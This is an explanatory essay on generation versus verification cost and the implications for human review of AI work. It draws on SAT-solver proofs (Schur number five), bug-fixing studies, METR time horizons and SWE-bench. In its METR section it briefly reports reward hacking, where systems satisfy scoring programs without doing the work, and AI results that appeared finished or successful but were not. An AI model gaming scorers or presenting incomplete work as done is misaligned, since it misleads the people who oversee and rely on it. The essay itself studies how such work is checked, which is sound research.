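# Long searches with short results and long artifacts: how checking cost differs, and what follows for review time

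## Search, output size and the cost of checking

Two programmers each spend forty hours on a task. One fixes a bug that every few days makes the payment service charge a customer twice. She reads logs, tries to reproduce the failure and rules out possible causes, then changes three lines. The other writes a 2,000-line module that exports invoices in a format the tax office requires. Task length, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, is the same for both.

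A colleague now has to decide whether to accept each piece of work. For the bug fix, he has three changed lines, perhaps with a paragraph of explanation, and no record of the week's failed attempts. For the module, he has 2,000 lines he has never seen, any of which could contain a mistake. Review time is the time he spends on the decision, not counting the hours a machine spends running tests.

The size of a result doesn't determine how much work it takes to become confident in it. The three-line fix is quicker to read than the module, but the reviewer may need hours to convince himself that it removes the cause of the double charge and doesn't just make it rarer. The double charge appeared only every few days, so an afternoon without one proves little. The module could be easier to check if the company has last year's invoices and a trusted set of exported files to compare against.

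### Where the hours go

Task length consists of search, which means trying, testing and discarding possibilities, and production, which means writing out what the worker delivers. In the bug hunt, nearly all forty hours are search, and the typing takes only minutes. The module also needs some search (a design that led nowhere, a library that proved too slow), but most of its hours go into writing lines that the reviewer will see. A task is search-heavy if most of its length comes from search and its result is short. It is artifact-heavy if most of its length comes from producing an artifact, meaning a result large enough that reading it takes substantial time.

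The NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, shows roughly how much search a small gain can take. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, both methods gave about 16 hours of human work per one-percent speed-up, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. METR calls the number very uncertain. When METR then set six AI models to work on the same problem, two of them, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress until careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. A training run in this project takes under two minutes, but one run is evidently not enough to establish a one-percent gain.

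Review time has three parts. The first is rebuilding context, which means working out what the surrounding code is supposed to do, what went wrong, and why the author thinks this change fixes it. The second is reading the result. The third is running outcome checks, which test what the result does without requiring the reviewer to read all of it. Examples are a test suite, a trial on old data or, for a formal proof, a proof-checking program.

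Of these, only reading time has to increase with output size, and only for a reviewer who reads everything. A reviewer who trusts the outcome checks may skip lines, at some risk. At the common guideline of 200 lines of code an hour, the 2,000-line module takes ten hours to read and the three-line fix about a minute. The time needed to understand context depends on how much of the surrounding system the change touches. Three lines that alter the order in which two processes claim a shared record may require the reviewer to understand both processes, while 2,000 lines behind a narrow interface may need very little background. The human part of an outcome check also hardly depends on size, since starting a test suite and reading its report takes the same few minutes for three lines as for 2,000. However, somebody has to have written tests that cover the new behavior, and a large module usually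 has more behavior to cover.

A long search can also add to the reviewer's work if the author doesn't provide context. If she hands over only three lines, a reviewer who wants to know that she found the real cause may have to repeat part of the search. A certificate is information delivered with a result that lets someone confirm the result without repeating the search. For the double charge, it could be a script that forces the two colliding requests to arrive together, so that the old code fails every time and the new code passes. The author supplies the certificate, and the reviewer performs the outcome check, often by running the certificate.

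The generation–verification gap is the time it takes to produce a result minus the time it takes to check it. If finding a bug takes 40 hours and checking it takes one, the gap is 39 hours. The gap can also be negative, when checking a result takes longer than producing it.

### Hard to find, quick to check

Computer science has an exact version of this idea. One example is the problem of finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051. Somebody working by hand would divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, failing 22 times before succeeding at 83, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. The result is its own certificate, since anyone can check it with one multiplication, without seeing the 22 failed divisions.

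The gap widens as the numbers get longer. With trial division, two more digits mean about ten times as many candidates to try in the worst case, while the multiplication gets only slightly longer. Better factoring methods exist, so this growth rate is specific to trial division. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of RSA, an encryption scheme whose designers relied on this difference. He also gives an example from differential equations. Courses teach techniques for solving them without justifying the techniques, which does little harm because anyone can check a proposed solution, however it was found, by substituting it into the equation.

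Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP, for "nondeterministic polynomial time". A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, with 83 as the certificate. A "yes" to any problem in NP can be checked quickly given its certificate, but many of these problems are also easy to solve.

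The definition is of limited use to a code reviewer for two reasons. First, it covers only "yes" answers. A single input can prove that a program sometimes crashes within its first thousand steps, but no single input can prove that the program behaves correctly on every input. The reviewer of the three-line fix needs to know both whether the double charge has stopped and whether the change breaks anything else, and a certificate for the first doesn't help with the second. Second, the definition counts machine steps. A certificate that a computer checks in a second may be far too long for a person to read, in which case the person has to trust the checking program.

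### Asymmetry of verification

Outside mathematics, the difficulty of checking work relative to doing it varies a great deal. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), collects examples of "asymmetry of verification", the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Sudoku and crosswords are simple examples. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research, can mean going through hundreds of websites, but anyone with a candidate answer can search directly for whether it meets the conditions. Wei's largest example is Instagram, which takes a team of engineers many years to build but which, he argues, a layperson can quickly confirm is working.

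In that last example, a layperson can see that photos load and comments appear, but not whether the site exposes private messages or loses data when a disk fails. Some of those years of engineering went into preventing such problems. The quick check is valid only for the behavior that someone exercises. Accepting a 2,000-line module because its exported files look right has the same weakness.

Wei finds that some tasks take about as much effort to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again, and for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code closely enough to trust it can take as long as writing one's own. Other tasks take more effort to check. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did. The most extreme case on Wei's list is also the shortest result, a diet of only bison and broccoli, which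 can be proposed in a few words but would take years of study to show whether it benefits a general population. Estimating review time from the length of the result would badly underestimate it in this case.

Wei also points out that people can improve the asymmetry by doing some work beforehand. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial. With test cases that cover a programming exercise well, nobody has to read the submitted code, and the practice site LeetCode works this way. But someone still has to write the tests. LeetCode can reuse them for every submission to the same exercise, whereas a company that needs one invoice module will use most of its tests only on that module, so the author or reviewer does nearly all of that work for a single module.

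Wei derives what he calls verifier's law from this asymmetry: the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He uses "proportional" loosely, since verifiability has no unit. He lists five properties that make a task more verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidates, scores them automatically and builds on the good ones, for problems such as fitting 11 unit hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. This is close to pure search with an easy check. If Wei is right, AI systems will improve fastest on work of this sort, and human reviewers will be left mostly with work that has no such check.

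### Longer tasks and a fixed supply of reviewers

A review-time scaling claim is a claim about whether review time grows more slowly than task length, in proportion to it, or faster. Suppose an expert needs one hour to review a four-hour task. If review time grows in proportion, a forty-hour task takes her ten hours to review, and she still gets four hours of work for each hour of review. If the review takes only three hours, she gets more than thirteen. If it takes fifty, she would save time by doing the task herself.

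Checking time matters because companies can start more copies of an AI agent in minutes but cannot add people able to judge the work as quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Roughly two in three of the longer tasks therefore still fail without help, and the failures are not always obvious. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes assignments that appeared finished but contained mistakes needing substantial human correction. Someone therefore has to check the successful results too, because they cannot be identified without review.

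*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of task length for AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the task's length. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the system a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty in human hours, and the AI system is typically several times faster. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports time horizons rising from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours on the last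 figure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about one human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

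The bug hunt and the module each take a work week. The bug hunt fits METR's notion of a long task better than factoring does. METR does not count searching ten million words for a few items as a long task, because many people could split up the text and search it in parallel. Trial division can be split up just as easily. METR's typical example of a task lasting many hours is repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

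The human times behind the measure leave out people who tried and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant. The omission probably matters most for search-heavy tasks, where the people who finish are partly those who guessed well early, though the calculation does not separate out those tasks. METR also compares its participants to new hires or freelancers with little prior context, and someone who knows the project would be faster. A reviewer often does know the project, so dividing his review time by METR's task length understates how long review takes relative to doing the work himself. Equal multiples of human time also do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in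 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the whole picture. From company data, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real internal tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, the latter after his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. These figures are not directly comparable with a 50% horizon, but he finds that estimates based on METR's measure at the same 80% level are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

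Part of that distance probably comes from checking. METR built its original suite from self-contained tasks that a program can score, so a 12-hour task in it may need almost no human review, whatever its result looks like. People still do some of the checking. METR launches six runs per task, about a thousand in all, and several human reviewers examine the runs flagged for reward hacking, where a system satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by program, performance dropped substantially. The November update adds tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations. No program could score those designs, so METR's researchers scored them by hand, and they considered none useful.

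## Schur number five: a short solution and a two-petabyte proof

A coloring of the whole numbers from 1 to n gives each number one of five colors. It is valid if no sum a + b = c has all three numbers in one color, where a and b may be the same number. Issai Schur proved a century ago that for any fixed number of colors, no valid coloring exists once n is large enough. Heule (2018) showed in *Schur Number Five* that the largest n with a valid five-color coloring is 160. This means that a valid coloring of 1 to 160 exists and that no valid coloring of 1 to 161 exists. A computer can check the first claim in a moment, but checking the second took a little over 36 CPU years, where a CPU year is one processor running for a year.

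The two-color version is small enough to do by hand. The numbers 1 to 4 have a valid coloring, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but the numbers 1 to 5 have none. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. Starting with 1 blue leads to the same contradiction with the colors swapped. The limit is 4 for two colors, 13 for three and 44 for four.

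### Checking a coloring of 160 numbers

The result is a list of 160 colors. A reviewer has to look at every sum a + b = c with c no larger than 160, counting 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 as the same sum. The number of sums that give c is half of c, rounded down, so 2 and 3 have one sum each, 4 and 5 have two each, and so on up to 160, which has 80. The total is

1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + … + 79 + 79 + 80 = 2 × 3,160 + 80 = 6,400.

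For each sum, the reviewer looks up three colors. At ten seconds a sum, this would take a person about 18 hours. A program of a few lines does it in well under a second, and anyone who doubts the program can write another.

The reviewer doesn't need to know how anyone found the coloring. Exoo found one in 1994 with an optimization algorithm, according to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019). Heule can compute one in less than a minute by forbidding the fifth color for the first few numbers. There are 2,447,113,088 valid colorings.

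A recent result on a variant of the problem shows how little checking a coloring depends on the history of the search. In the "weak" version, a and b must be different numbers, which makes longer colorings possible. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that the limit for five colors was 196, but an unpublished note by Fred Rowley gave a coloring of 1 to 207. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues, 2026) reports a different one, found in about 107 seconds using hints from that note. Checking it means testing 10,609 sums. The project had also used a language model to evolve a coloring program, which reached 195. The team did not fully preserve the model version and settings of the winning run, so nobody can reconstruct that search, though anyone can still check both colorings.

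### Ruling out 161

There are 5^161 ways to color the numbers from 1 to 161, or about 3.4 × 10^112, far too many to try one at a time. Heule turned the question into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. (SAT is short for "satisfiability".)

The formula has 805 yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a number with a color, such as "17 is green". Some of its rules require every number to have exactly one color. The rest forbid a, b and c from all having the same color whenever a + b = c. There are 6,480 such sums up to 161, so with five colors there are 32,400 rules of this second kind. A valid coloring exists exactly when some choice of yes and no for the variables satisfies every rule.

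Heule then added rules to remove duplicates. Renaming the colors turns a valid coloring into another valid coloring, so the solver would otherwise explore 5! = 120 versions of each coloring. The solver only has to consider colorings in which 1 has the first color and 2 has the second, with more complicated rules for the other three colors. Extra rules are risky in an impossibility proof, because a wrong one could exclude a real solution. Heule therefore produced a separate 35-megabyte proof that if the original formula has a solution, the new one does too.

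Next, a program split the problem into parts. It picked a variable, such as "17 is green", and created one branch where it was true and one where it was false. It kept splitting until each branch looked easy. This produced 10,330,615 parts, each with 13 to 62 assumptions. Heule first ran every part with the numbers up to 160. A part with no solution up to 160 has none up to 161 either, so only the 961 parts that had solutions needed a second run.

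Within a part, the solver makes a guess and follows its consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a rule that forbids the combination of choices responsible. Heule, in *Schur Number Five*, the web page that accompanies the paper, gives a small example with two colors and the numbers 1 to 9, where a and b must differ. The first line of its proof amounts to the rule that 1 and 4 are not both blue. Suppose they were:

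- 1 + 4 = 5, so 5 is red.
- 1 + 3 = 4, so 3 is red.
- 2 + 3 = 5, so 2 is blue.
- 2 + 4 = 6, so 6 is red.
- 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 is blue.
- 1 + 8 = 9, so 8 is red.
- 3 + 5 = 8, but all three are red.

That one rule disposes of 128 of the 512 possible colorings, and the whole proof needs only four such patterns.

The proof for 161 is a log of such rules in the order the solver added them. The log for each part ends with the conclusion that the part's assumptions cannot all hold. A final 10,330,614 steps then join the parts in pairs. For example, if there is no solution with 17 green and none with 17 not green, there is no solution at all.

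Solving took just over 14 CPU years, but 2,400 copies of the solver running in parallel finished in less than three days. The copies added 11 trillion rules, which would take a person about 350,000 years to read at one rule a second without a break. The log took up 0.88 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) as the solver wrote it and 2.18 petabytes in the form that the final checker reads, even after compression.

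To check a rule, a program assumes the rule is false and follows the consequences to a contradiction, as in the example. The slow part is finding which earlier rules to apply. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced a format called LRAT that lists those earlier rules next to each new one, in the order the checker needs them. For the rule about 1 and 4, the list would point to the seven sums above. Adding these hints to the proof for 161 took about 20.5 CPU years, and checking the proof with the hints took another 15.6.

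Checking therefore took 36 CPU years, compared with 14 for solving. Even if adding the hints counts as part of producing the proof, the final check alone took slightly longer than the solving.

### One example or every case

One example is enough to show that something exists, but showing that nothing of the kind exists requires ruling out every candidate. If nobody knows an argument that covers all the candidates at once, this can mean writing down the whole search. A search record is the log of steps taken on the way to a result, including failed attempts. A reviewer doesn't need one to check the 160-number coloring, but the proof for 161 is essentially a search record in a form that a program can check.

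The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates, as "yes" answers do in NP. "Is this formula impossible to satisfy?" is in coNP, because a single solution proves that the answer is no. Whether every "yes" to this question also has a short certificate is an open problem. Most computer scientists expect that some do not, which would mean that some impossible formulas have only very long proofs, though the formula for 161 need not be one of them.

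The length of a solver's proof also depends on how the solver reasons. Most people accept without proof that ten pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only nine. A solver's proof of this fact, which Szeider (2026) uses as a test case in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, is 63 megabytes long. Heule's method produced a two-petabyte proof for 161, and somebody may yet find a much shorter one. In *Everything's Bigger in Texas*, Heule doubts, reasonably but without proof, that this will happen for many problems of this type. He calls the belief in undiscovered compact proofs a "stubborn assumption" and points out that small cases in the same area of mathematics typically need large case splits too.

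A failed search shows much less without a proof. Vicenzi and colleagues fixed the colors of fourteen numbers in advance and required a repeating pattern between 100 and 120. The solver found a coloring, so these restrictions did not weaken the result. If it had found nothing, valid colorings of 1 to 207 that broke the restrictions could still have existed. A security audit that reports no vulnerabilities has the same limitation, because it usually comes with no proof that it covered everything.

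### Pythagorean triples

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem uses two colors and replaces a + b = c with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) shows that a valid coloring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A computer can check the coloring in a second. The impossibility proof takes up almost 200 terabytes (0.2 petabytes).

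The failure of 7,825 can be explained in two lines. In every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same color, while 625 and 7,800 both have the other one. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so neither color is left for 7,825. A reader can confirm both equations on a calculator, but the claim about every valid coloring is harder to check because it says that no exception exists, and its only known support is a computer search. A reviewer who judged the result by the length of this explanation would expect to finish in a few minutes.

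Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a 68-gigabyte certificate. It contains only the case split, which lists the assumptions that define each case, whereas the compressed proof takes up 14 terabytes. A reader has to run the solver again to recreate the rest of the proof, which takes about 13,000 CPU hours, and checking the recreated proof takes about 16,000 more. The original work took 35,000 CPU hours, so someone who starts from the certificate still does more than four-fifths as much computing. Szeider reports that the link to the file was dead as of August 2026.

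### How much machine time checking takes

The first check of the Pythagorean proof used an ordinary program, which could have had bugs. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp repeated the check with a formally verified checker, one mathematically proven never to accept a wrong result. The verified checker was much slower. The table also includes two of Szeider's cases. One is the claim that every red-blue coloring of the numbers 1 to 312 contains three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones. The other is a graph problem connected to tiling space with cubes.

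| Impossibility proof | Solving | Checking, including any conversion | Checking ÷ solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, ordinary checker (Heule and colleagues) | 35,000 CPU hours | 16,000 CPU hours | 0.5 |
| Pythagorean triples, verified checker (*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*) | 508 CPU days to recreate the proof | 3,479 CPU days | 6.8 |
| Schur number five (Heule) | 14 CPU years | 36 CPU years | 2.6 |
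| Evenly spaced numbers up to 312 (Szeider) | 4,045 CPU hours | 1,087 CPU hours | 0.3 |
| Cube-tiling graph (Szeider) | 51 CPU hours | 199 CPU hours | 3.9 |

These ratios come from different machines and methods, so small differences between them mean little. But checking takes about a quarter to seven times as long as solving, so machine checking time in these cases is roughly proportional to search time. The gap is far larger for factoring, where one multiplication checks the answer without repeating any of the search.

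Since 2018, newer solvers have become able to write the hints themselves, which removes the conversion step that took 20.5 CPU years for Schur number five. Szeider's tool checks the proof while the solver is still producing it, so nobody has to store it. He tested this on 174 terabytes of proofs for a geometry problem and estimates that the checking took about 21% as long as the solving. The disadvantage is that no proof remains to be checked again later. Szeider does not claim the final theorem from that run, because an earlier version of his tool recorded assumptions that contradict each other, and repairing this would mean solving the whole problem again.

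### What a person still has to read

None of this machine time counts as review time, and nobody reads the two-petabyte proof. A mathematician deciding whether to believe that 161 is impossible can leave the proof to a checker, but she needs some reason to trust the checker and the formula.

Testing the solver would not be enough. In *Brute trust*, Heule (2018) describes a technique that had passed tests on a million small problems and was used in one of the best solvers of its time. After studying the code for a few weeks, he constructed a formula that had a solution, but the solver reported none because of a deep conceptual error in the technique. That is a lot of expert review for one technique, and solvers change all the time.

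A verified checker makes that kind of review unnecessary. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved that if their checker accepts any supposed proof for any formula, the formula has no solution. The theorem covers proofs from buggy solvers and files with errors, so the reader doesn't have to trust the solver or the program that adds the hints. She does have to read the theorem's statement and trust the system that verified it. The statement is the same for a one-kilobyte proof and a two-petabyte one, so one reading covers every later use of the checker.

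She also has to read the encoder, the program that writes the formula. For Schur number five, this was the only step Heule did not check with a theorem prover. He chose not to because the encoder can be written in a dozen lines of straightforward code. The encoder for Pythagorean triples has 19 lines. At 200 lines an hour, either one takes less than six minutes to read, though understanding why the rules capture the problem will take longer.

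For an impossibility claim, she should mainly look for rules that don't belong. If the encoder leaves out a rule, the formula becomes easier to satisfy, so showing that it is still impossible proves more than necessary. An extra rule, such as one that treats 2 + 3 as 6, could make the formula impossible even though a valid coloring exists. Running the same encoder for 160 is a useful test because the solver finds colorings that pass the 6,400-sum check. The claim about 160 doesn't depend on the encoder, since the reviewer can test the coloring directly.

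According to *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024), anyone who accepts such a proof must be convinced that the encoding is correct, that the program implements it correctly and that the verifier is correct. No formal method can guarantee that the encoding is correct, because somebody has to judge whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask.

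That judgment can take much longer when the formula is less directly related to the question. The geometry problem that Szeider reran asks whether 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, always include six that form an empty convex hexagon. Translating points in the plane into yes-or-no variables takes a real mathematical argument. Subercaseaux and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024), checked that argument in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Because the encoding is proved as well, a reader only has to check the statement of the theorem and trust Lean and any checker outside it.

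Szeider's tool comes with a complete example of this kind, the proof that the limit for four colors is 44. Solving and checking the four-color case takes a few minutes on a single processor core. The five-color case took 50 CPU years, although that project used different software. The statement a person has to read is the same in both cases, except that 4 becomes 5 and 44 becomes 160.

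## Debugging that ends in a small fix

A proof checker can confirm that a bug fix is right only if somebody has written down exactly what the program should do, and for most software nobody has. The reviewer has to rely on tests, on the author's explanation and on his own reading of the code. One well-documented case is a 2007 bug in `find`, a standard Unix program that lists files meeting given conditions. Its developers repaired the bug with two lines. Twelve other programmers later diagnosed and repaired it again, in an experiment that Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017) describe in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*

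### From bug report to patch

In version 4.3.6 of `find`, the sign before the number in the `-mtime` option had no effect. The option `-mtime -2` should list files modified less than two days ago, `-mtime +2` should list older files, and `-mtime 2` should list only files that are two whole days old.

Metzler (2007), in *[bug #20005] find -mtime [+-n]" is broken (behaves as "-mtime n")*, forwarded a report from a user, Roderich Schupp. Schupp had four files dated 25 to 28 May and ran `find` shortly after midnight on 29 May. When he searched for files less than three days old, he got only the one from 25 May, which was three days old. He added that version 4.3.5 had worked. Metzler repeated the test and got the same result. About 39 hours after Metzler's message, Youngman (2007), a maintainer of `find`, replied under the same title that he had fixed the bug, and attached a patch.

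Schupp's commands reproduce the failure but don't show its cause, which is in the code that interprets the command line. For an argument such as "-2", the program keeps a pointer, `timearg`, to the next character to read. A function called `get_comp_type` reads a minus sign there as "less than", a plus sign as "more than" and anything else as "exactly", then moves the pointer past any sign. The program calls this function twice with the same pointer, first on line 3109 and then, from inside another function, on line 3038. By the second call, the pointer has already moved to the 2, so `get_comp_type` finds no sign and returns "exactly".

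Youngman's patch adds one line before the call on line 3109 and another after it:

```
const char *orig_timearg = timearg;
timearg = orig_timearg;
```

Anyone who knows C can see that these lines save a pointer and put it back. They don't show what moved the pointer or why that matters. They also leave the existing code unchanged, including the three places that explain the bug.

At 200 lines an hour, reading the patch takes 36 seconds. Participants took an average of 55.5 minutes to diagnose and repair this bug, according to DBGBench, the dataset from the experiment. They didn't have to reproduce it, since the researchers gave them a shortened report and a test that failed because of the bug.

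An automatic search for the fault would have saved only part of that time. Böhme and colleagues tried a technique that ranks statements by how closely running them is associated with failing tests. It tied 26 statements for first place, including the one on line 3109. A programmer would still have had to work out which of the 26 mattered and why.

For this bug, 92% of participants' patches were correct. One of the wrong patches restored the pointer only after a minus sign. With that patch, `-mtime -2` works and the supplied test passes, but `-mtime +2` is still broken.

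### Twenty-seven bugs and twelve programmers

To recruit for the experiment, Böhme and colleagues wrote to more than 2,000 developers and advertised on freelance platforms, then invited 89 people with enough experience in C. Only twelve finished, eleven professional software engineers and one researcher. Each received $540.

The participants worked on 27 real bugs in `find` and in `grep`, a program that searches text for a pattern. They were unfamiliar with the code, which runs to about 17,000 lines in `find` and 19,000 in `grep`. For each bug they had to point out the faulty code, explain how the error came about and write a patch. Together they spent 29 working days, according to the times they reported themselves. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 45 minutes a bug, which probably shortened the work on the hardest ones.

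On average, a participant spent 32 minutes diagnosing a bug and 16 minutes fixing it. Over all the bugs, each person spent an average of 14 hours 20 minutes on diagnosis and 7 hours 11 minutes on fixing. Fixing takes up an even smaller share of everyday debugging, because somebody also has to reproduce the bug. In *How Developers Diagnose and Repair Software Bugs*, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues surveyed 180 people, most of them professional developers. Respondents said that diagnosis took about half of their debugging time and that reproducing a bug took about as long as patching it, so by their estimate patching takes about a quarter of the time.

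The median patch changed three lines. Four of the 27 bugs were very difficult to diagnose. Three of these were in `grep`, and its developers had fixed each by changing a single line. Participants needed between 58 and 68 minutes on average for each of those three. The fourth, in `find`, took them 88 minutes, and its official fix adds 80 lines and deletes 30. That fix is about a hundred times as long as each of the other three, but the bug took participants at most about one and a half times as long.

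The explanations were longer than the patches. A typical diagnosis referred to ten statements in three or four places, often in different functions or files. In 31% of cases, as with Youngman's two lines, the patch changed none of the statements in the diagnosis, so a reviewer who looks only at the changed lines never sees the faulty code.

These bugs were also easier to pin down than many, because all of them were reproducible and both programs are single-threaded. The intermittent double charge in the payment service would not have qualified for the experiment.

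### Passing the test without being correct

The researchers called a patch plausible if it passed the test that had failed before. To count as correct, it also had to pass their code review, which meant that it introduced no new errors and that no other test would fail because of the original bug. Of the 290 patches, 282 (97%) were plausible and 182 (63%) were correct. So 100 patches, more than a third of those that passed the test, were still wrong.

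The 108 incorrect patches failed review for these reasons:

- **Regression (60 patches).** The patch broke something that used to work. In one bug, `grep` ignored its standard input when a user told it to skip devices. One participant reversed the condition for skipping, after which `grep` read the standard input but skipped everything else it was supposed to search.
- **Incomplete fix (22).** The bug remained for some inputs, as with the patch that repaired `-mtime -2` but not `-mtime +2`.
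- **Symptom only (19).** The visible failure went away but its cause stayed. When links between directories formed a loop, `find` stopped because an internal safety check failed. One patch deleted the safety check.
- **Incorrect workaround (7).** The patch changed something that should have stayed as it was, such as a third-party library.

Most participants were content with the supplied test. They reported writing new tests for 24% of the patches and running the program's existing test suite for only 10%, though some may have run it without mentioning it. Even passing the existing suite would not have shown that a patch was correct. According to DBGBench's *Automated Repair Techniques*, the developers of `find` have written more than 1,000 test cases, and a patch can pass all of them and still fail a code review.

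Time spent on diagnosis seems to have helped. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Böhme and colleagues found that participants who submitted a correct patch had spent 25% longer on diagnosis, or about five minutes more, than those who submitted a wrong one. They didn't assign diagnosis times at random, so more careful programmers may simply have both spent longer on diagnosis and written better patches.

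The experiment also gives a rough estimate of review time. Two researchers needed about two days to go through the patches together. At eight hours a day, that is 32 person-hours for 290 patches, or less than seven minutes per patch. But there were almost eleven patches for every bug, and the reviewers had to understand each bug only once. The review took 71 minutes per bug, longer than the 48 minutes an average participant took to diagnose and fix one. A reviewer who sees one patch for one bug would probably need between seven and 71 minutes, depending on how much of the time goes into understanding the bug. The researchers also had the participants' explanations to work from, which ordinary reviewers may not get.

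### Patch size and fix time in SWE-bench Verified

Twenty-seven bugs in two C programs are too few to show how patch size changes with task length. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, has 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects, and about 87% of them are bug fixes. Each task gives an AI system the code and a description of a problem that the project's developers later solved.

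Experienced engineers estimated how long someone familiar with the code would need for each task. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Brand and Denain (2025), compares these estimates with the size of the original human patches. The last column below adds the time a reviewer would need to read an average patch at 200 lines an hour.

| Estimated time to fix | Share of tasks | Average changed lines | Time to read them |
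|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 | 1.5 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 | 4 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 | 15 minutes |

Only three tasks had an estimate above four hours, too few for a useful average.

Longer tasks in this benchmark have larger patches. If we count tasks in the middle range as half an hour and tasks in the longest range as two hours, the longest tasks take four times as long to fix, and their patches have 3.6 times as many lines. Reading a patch would then take roughly an eighth of the task's length in both ranges, so the work of a reviewer who read only patches would grow almost in proportion to task length.

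This relationship may not hold for a forty-hour bug hunt. The benchmark contains almost nothing longer than four hours, and its makers kept only changes that came with new tests and a clear problem description, which favors small, isolated bugs. The times are also estimates, and if the engineers judged partly by patch size, the relationship between time and patch size is partly circular. When METR had engineers work on four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, according to Brand and Denain. Four tasks prove little, but an 84-minute search in the group whose patches average five lines looks much like the one-line fixes in `grep`.

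### What project maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified tests fixes automatically. OpenAI explains that a patch must pass tests that failed before the original fix, which show whether the patch solves the problem, and tests that passed before it, which show whether the patch breaks anything else. But the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers touched. Brand and Denain cite Wang and colleagues, who ran the complete test suites and found that some AI-written patches had broken other parts of the project.

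In March 2026, METR published a comparison of these automatic verdicts with those of people who maintain the code. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. The changes came from five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Nearly all of the changes had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected.

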